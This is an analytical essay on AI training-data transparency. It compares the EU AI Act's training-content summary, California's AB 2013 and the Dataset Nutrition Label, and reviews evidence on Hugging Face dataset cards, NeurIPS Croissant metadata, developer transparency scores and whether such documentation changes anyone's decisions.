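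Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks, such as large language models) to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce it by demanding information, evaluating models, restricting or withdrawing them from the EU market, and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

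The Commission published the official template in July 2025. Like the label, it covers where data came from, but the two have little else in common.

| Subject | Dataset Nutrition Label | EU training-content summary |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One dataset | All the data used to train one model |
| Sources | Who collected and paid for the data, and how they collected them | Names of large public datasets, general descriptions of private ones, and a list of the main websites scraped |
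| Amount | Size of the dataset | A broad range for each type of data |
| People in the data | Which subpopulations are included | Languages, with room for other general characteristics |
| Use | Intended and high-risk uses | No equivalent field |
| Known problems | Warnings about what could go wrong with a model built on the data | No equivalent field |
| Rights | The dataset's licence | How the provider respected copyright holders' opt-outs |
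| Cleaning | Cleaning and curation | Steps to remove illegal content |
| Outside checks | Ethical and technical reviews | No equivalent field |

The summary can be general about the size of the training data. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so two models in the same range could differ in training data by a factor of 10,000. The template requires more detail about websites. A large provider has to list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, by amount of content.

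The summary's intended readers explain the missing fields. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, a commentary on an earlier template proposed by Open Future and Mozilla, groups the summary with datasheets and nutrition labels but stresses its different legal purpose, which is to help people with a legitimate interest use their rights under EU law. For example, a novelist who wants to know whether a company copied her books would not be helped by a warning about which predictions the data support.

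### California's version

California's AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data under twelve headings. These include the data's sources, whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, how it cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data. Unlike the EU template, AB 2013 has a heading for how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose. The statute sets no penalty of its own.

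OpenAI's disclosure shows how little a developer may end up revealing. Orr (2026) reports in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the company says it uses publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. A photographer could not tell from this whether OpenAI had used her photographs.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013. It argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment's protection of private property by forcing the company to reveal trade secrets, and violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. Orr reports that a federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026 and that the company is appealing.

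No source shows that the Data Nutrition Project shaped the text of either law, or of any other. The CLeAR paper appeared too late to shape the AI Act, on 21 May 2024, the day EU governments gave the Act their final approval. Annex IV of the Act uses the word "datasheets", but so did the Commission's proposal of April 2021, more than a year before Chmielinski spoke at the workshop. The word doesn't establish that Gebru and colleagues influenced the drafters either, since engineers have long used it for components. The project's documented policy work was advising and taking part in discussions about standards.

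### Whether summaries help

The best argument for a summary is that outsiders can use a list of sources to investigate questions the developer did not predict. Hugging Face illustrates this with FineWeb, a public collection of web pages from about 4 million domains. The 1,000 largest domains account for 13% of its pages, and the 10,000 largest for 28%. A publisher could search such a list for its own site, and a researcher could check whether American news sites dominated it. The official template's 10% rule would require a large provider using FineWeb to list roughly 400,000 domains. A small company may stop at 1,000, which would leave most of its web data unlisted.

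Developers object that their choice of data helps make a model good, and that a detailed account would help competitors copy it. This concern is reasonable for exact proportions or private suppliers, which could reveal how a company gets better results with the same computing power, but much weaker for broad categories of data that every large developer uses. Under the Act, the Commission is to take trade secrets into account, which Hugging Face interprets as giving them due consideration but not "absolute deference". But each concession a regulator makes to this objection leaves less information in the summary for the people it is meant to serve.

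*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines why disclosure rules disappoint, drawing partly on evidence from nutrition labels on food. It distinguishes a specification gap, where a rule requires the wrong information for its goal, from an enforcement gap, where nobody makes companies comply, and an outcome gap, where companies comply but little changes. California's law is vulnerable to all three. The EU has a regulator that can fine companies, which should narrow the enforcement gap, but fines can't make a copyright summary useful to a clinician who wants to know whether a model will work for her patients.

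In his October 2026 article, Orr argues that more detail would not be enough, because a list of contents shows what went into a dataset but not why, and people need the reasons to challenge a decision. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, and outsiders don't know how these choose which pages to fetch. Earlier research found that such choices can favour older, well-connected English-language sites. A summary might list all of those sites without showing that a ranking rule had given newer or less-connected ones lower priority.

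He also objects to how people write documentation after the fact. Developers improvise and change their minds while building a dataset, but the finished document describes an orderly process. Readers therefore cannot tell that the developers could have chosen differently.

His argument about crawlers is persuasive, but he slightly understates what California requires, since AB 2013 makes developers state the purpose of the datasets and of any cleaning. A developer can meet both requirements with a sentence about improving performance, so the difficulty is partly enforcement. Written reasons can also be self-serving, and a company facing copyright lawsuits has a strong incentive to have its lawyers draft them.

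The label is open to some of the same criticism. It covers use and risk in more detail than either legal summary, but the team that made the 2025 dermatology label also wrote it after the dataset was complete. Chmielinski and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers lose information when they leave documentation until the end, and recommended that developers record decisions as they make them. Neither the EU template nor AB 2013 requires developers to publish such a record.

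## How far dataset documentation had become routine by 2026

Disclosure rules do little good unless developers write the documents properly and somebody acts on them. A hospital that downloads a collection of X-rays, for example, may get a description that is almost blank, or long but wrong, and its engineers may never read even a complete and correct one. Researchers have counted how many datasets have descriptions and, to some extent, measured how complete they are. They have rarely checked whether the descriptions are accurate, and they have hardly studied whether they change anyone's decisions.

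### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

Most of the counts come from Hugging Face, where a dataset can have a dataset card, a description page that the uploader usually writes from a template. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined 24,065 datasets that were on the site on 16 March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a card, but 6,578 of the cards were empty, so only 7,433 datasets (30.9%) had a card with any content.

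The most used datasets were much better documented. The 7,433 datasets with cards accounted for 95.0% of all downloads, so most downloads came with a card even though most datasets had none. Yang and colleagues also checked whether each card had content in all five sections that the Hugging Face community recommends: description, structure, creation, considerations for use, and additional information. They found that 86.0% of cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets did, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, or people may document a dataset more carefully when they know it has an audience. The study can't separate these two explanations.

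The 86.0% is also a generous measure of quality, because software looked for the section titles and accepted any text under them. In the top 100 cards, the description section took up 36.2% of the text and the structure section 33.6%. The section on considerations for use took up 2.1%. It covers social impact, biases and limitations, which the Dataset Nutrition Label was designed to highlight.

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, a 2023 study, coded the content of 321 dataset cards. It found that 10 of the template's 19 subsections were each empty in at least 57% of the cards, and that only 18% of the cards explained who had produced the source data.

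The site hosted 570,802 datasets on 1 December 2025, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), nearly 24 times as many as in the 2023 count. No comparable count of cards seems to exist for the larger site, but narrower studies suggest that the old pattern continued. *No Language Data Left Behind* (2025), which ranked Chinese, Japanese and Korean datasets by downloads, reports that documentation quality declined further down the list. *AdaQE-CG* (2026), which collected 6,481 dataset cards in August 2025, reports that many fields on the site were unfilled. Model documentation was also incomplete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers 97,940 records generated from Hugging Face models, which on average contained 19.5% of the expected model-card information.

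The most detailed recent figures on datasets come from papers instead of cards. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) checked 602 papers that introduced datasets, most of them heavily downloaded, for 30 kinds of information. The average paper contained 19.2 of the 30, or 64%. Nearly all gave the dataset's name, creator and description, and more than 90% discussed its limitations and uses. Fewer than a quarter said when the team collected the data, which a developer would want to know before training a model on current slang, for example.

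People checked the results for only 102 of these papers, and an AI model labelled the other 500 without review. The sample also favours well-documented work, since most datasets on Hugging Face have no paper. But Arda and colleagues counted only what each paper contained, and a dataset's card may fill some of the gaps.

### What NeurIPS requires

Since 2025, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has required anyone submitting a new dataset to include a file in Croissant, a machine-readable format. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) explains that the file gives general facts such as the name and licence, lists the data files, and describes the columns and the type of value in each. It can also record which examples are for training and which are for testing. A program can then load the data without anyone first working out the layout.

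Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Harvard Dataverse all generate a basic Croissant file automatically. This makes compliance easy, but having a file no longer shows that anybody has thought about the data. The automatic files also contain mistakes. Al Attrach and colleagues found that platforms recorded numerical IDs as text and omitted the structure of some medical and satellite data.

NeurIPS reported that most accepted papers in 2025 included the required metadata, but among initial submissions, 11.9% lacked the licence, 4.9% the description and 3.5% the web address. Croissant has an extension for "responsible AI" information, such as how people collected the data and what biases it may have. The extension was optional in 2025, and very few authors used it.

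For 2026 the conference made it compulsory, as Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*. Under the NeurIPS guidelines, authors must describe:

- the dataset's limitations, including uses they advise against
- known or suspected biases
- personal or sensitive information
- the uses for which they have shown the data to be valid
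- possible social effects, good and bad
- whether any of the data are synthetic
- the datasets it derives from
- how people or software collected, labelled and cleaned the data.

Reviewers look for this information, and NeurIPS may reject a paper that lacks it. It is unclear how many authors complied in 2026. The conference's tool checks whether the file is valid and sufficiently complete and whether the data will load, but it would not detect a false statement about bias.

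Several of these fields closely match the label's, especially those on unsuitable uses and under-represented groups. But Vanschoren and colleagues credit the team behind the Croissant extension and don't mention the Data Nutrition Project, so the similarity doesn't show that the label influenced the fields. Arda and colleagues do cite the label, along with datasheets and data statements, but as an example of written documentation that is expensive to produce and hard to reuse at scale.

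### What the leading developers disclose

The companies that build the best-known models have disclosed much less about their data than NeurIPS now asks of an academic team. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of them about training data. Those 20 include the main sources of each kind of data, the mix of languages, and whether an outsider could rebuild the dataset from the description.

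Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs 66. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. These scores cover every topic in the index, but training data was among the most opaque. Companies scored poorly for disclosing how they acquired their data and its basic properties, and they had also scored poorly on data in both earlier editions. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, so a buyer can't tell whether a high test score came from ability or from having seen the questions.

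The fall from 58 overstates how much companies' behaviour changed, because Wan and colleagues replaced many indicators and made others stricter. IBM's score is more informative because it shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the inputs to their models, including data and computing power. Business customers can demand answers before signing a contract, which may explain part of the gap.

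Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also scored slightly higher, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. This was an early test, because the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules on these models. Wan and colleagues did not expect market forces alone to improve transparency on several of the most opaque topics.

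Even when developers publish extensive documentation, readers may struggle to compare it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) studied the documentation of five frontier models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. It found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, and licence information appeared under eight. The study covers models, but dataset documentation has the same difficulty wherever authors choose their own headings. A fixed layout, which both Croissant and the label have, is a good remedy.

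How complete a developer's documentation appears also depends on the checklist, so the same documentation could score well on one and badly on another. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI at about 80%, while Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100. The *Atlas* assigns 45% of its marks to safety evaluations and critical risks and only 15% to data, and it uses AI models to assess web search results. Wan and colleagues also asked about subjects such as energy use and who a company's customers are.

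### Whether anyone decides differently

Karen Boyd's 2021 study is the best-known experiment on whether datasheets help engineers spot ethical problems in training data. Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while completing a task with it. The eleven who also received a datasheet opened it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others.

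This is encouraging, because people often worry that nobody reads documentation. But the groups were tiny, and people may be more conscientious when they know a researcher is listening than when they are on a deadline. Mentioning a problem also doesn't mean that someone would reject the dataset or fix it.

There is little other evidence. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications, of which 51 proposed a documentation tool and eight studied tools or documentation in practice. It found that only 12 of the 51 proposals included any evaluation. None of the eight studies, which include Boyd's, tests the Dataset Nutrition Label. The review's searches ended in February 2025, but the label's makers still considered its effects underexplored that November.

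A fair test would not be very hard to run. Researchers could ask developers to choose between several skin-image datasets, giving some developers labels, some datasheets and some neither, and then measure how well the resulting models worked on darker skin. Without the datasheet group, a good result for the labels would show only that some information is better than none.

Interviews suggest that problems with documentation often begin while it is being written. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues cite research by Heger and colleagues, who found that practitioners had trouble connecting the questions on a form with their ethical implications and working out what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know.

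The NeurIPS survey comes closest to evidence from real decisions, because reviewers help decide which papers the conference accepts. Among respondents, 69% found the automatic metadata reports useful or very useful, and 70% said a compliance checklist made their work more efficient. However, only 155 of the 2,680 reviewers replied, and the survey collected opinions without comparing papers reviewed with and without the reports. Eleven percent of respondents had judged a dataset paper without directly inspecting the data.

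### Who does the work

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues argue that the tools' design helps explain why so few people use them. They class both published versions of the label as "frameworks" with "hybrid" automation, meaning that a person writes part of the content and software helps produce the document. They group the label with tools meant to help users scrutinise a dataset, rather than with those meant to make its creators reflect. They found little evidence that the designs in either group achieved their purpose.

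The main complaint in the review is about labour. One study it covered found that creating a template for IBM's FactSheets could take between six and 24 hours, and documentation also involves less visible work. A datasheet includes a question about how much the people who collected the data were paid. The engineer filling it in may have to get the answer from a contractor or another department, which may not have kept a record. Other questions require someone, often with no training in ethics, to judge who might be harmed. The tools' designers generally leave this work to an individual and seldom discuss what the employer would have to provide. Thirty of the 51 proposals did not mention involving the people affected in the design, and only two both consulted them and built their input into the tool.

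The review shows that designers neglect the subject, but it does not show that the workload deters people. Its evidence comes from publications, and the reviewers did not interview practitioners or examine companies' private tools. Still, the explanation fits the Hugging Face figures, which show that people fill in the easy technical sections and skip the ones that need thought.

The strongest reply is that software, templates and rules can do most of this work for people. Software already does most of it for technical facts. Al Attrach and colleagues built a tool that reads the data files, and its output agreed with existing metadata or official standards in 97% to 100% of comparisons across several fields. It took less than 33 seconds on each of nine datasets, including very large sets of hospital records, whereas writing a Croissant file by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes. But a person still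 has to supply the responsible-AI fields.

Arda and colleagues tried to fill in those fields too, by having AI models extract the answers from papers. The best of 24 systems scored 0.71 out of 1. Newer models will probably do better, but they can't extract answers that the papers don't contain, and 35.6% of the responsible-AI fields had no answer in the 102 papers that people checked. An AI agent with access to a team's code and messages might recover some of the missing facts, which would make automation a much better reply than it is with tools that work only from finished files and papers.

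Automation also loses one of the intended benefits of datasheets. Gebru and colleagues advised against automating them because answering the questions was meant to make creators think. A team that has to list the dialects missing from its speech recordings might record them, but a warning that software writes afterwards only helps the next user.

Templates have the weakest record of the three. Hugging Face offered one well before the 2023 counts, and most datasets still had no usable card. The popular datasets show that people will complete a template when something else gives them a reason to.

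Requiring documentation gets authors to complete more of it, judging by a rough comparison from the 2025 conference. The same authors, preparing the same file, mostly completed the compulsory fields and ignored the optional ones. But hosting sites filled in the compulsory fields automatically, so the rule can't explain all of the difference. The 2026 results should be more revealing, because authors now have to write the responsible-AI fields themselves. Mostly boilerplate answers would strengthen the case that documentation needs organisational support, while thoughtful ones would weaken it.

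A conference also reaches few datasets. The NeurIPS track received 1,995 submissions in 2025, and Hugging Face was gaining about that many datasets every two days. Hugging Face could make the same fields compulsory, but an uploader in a hurry could just type "no known biases". Someone who knew the data would have to catch this, and the Data Nutrition Project had already found at the Humanitarian Data Exchange that there are few such people.
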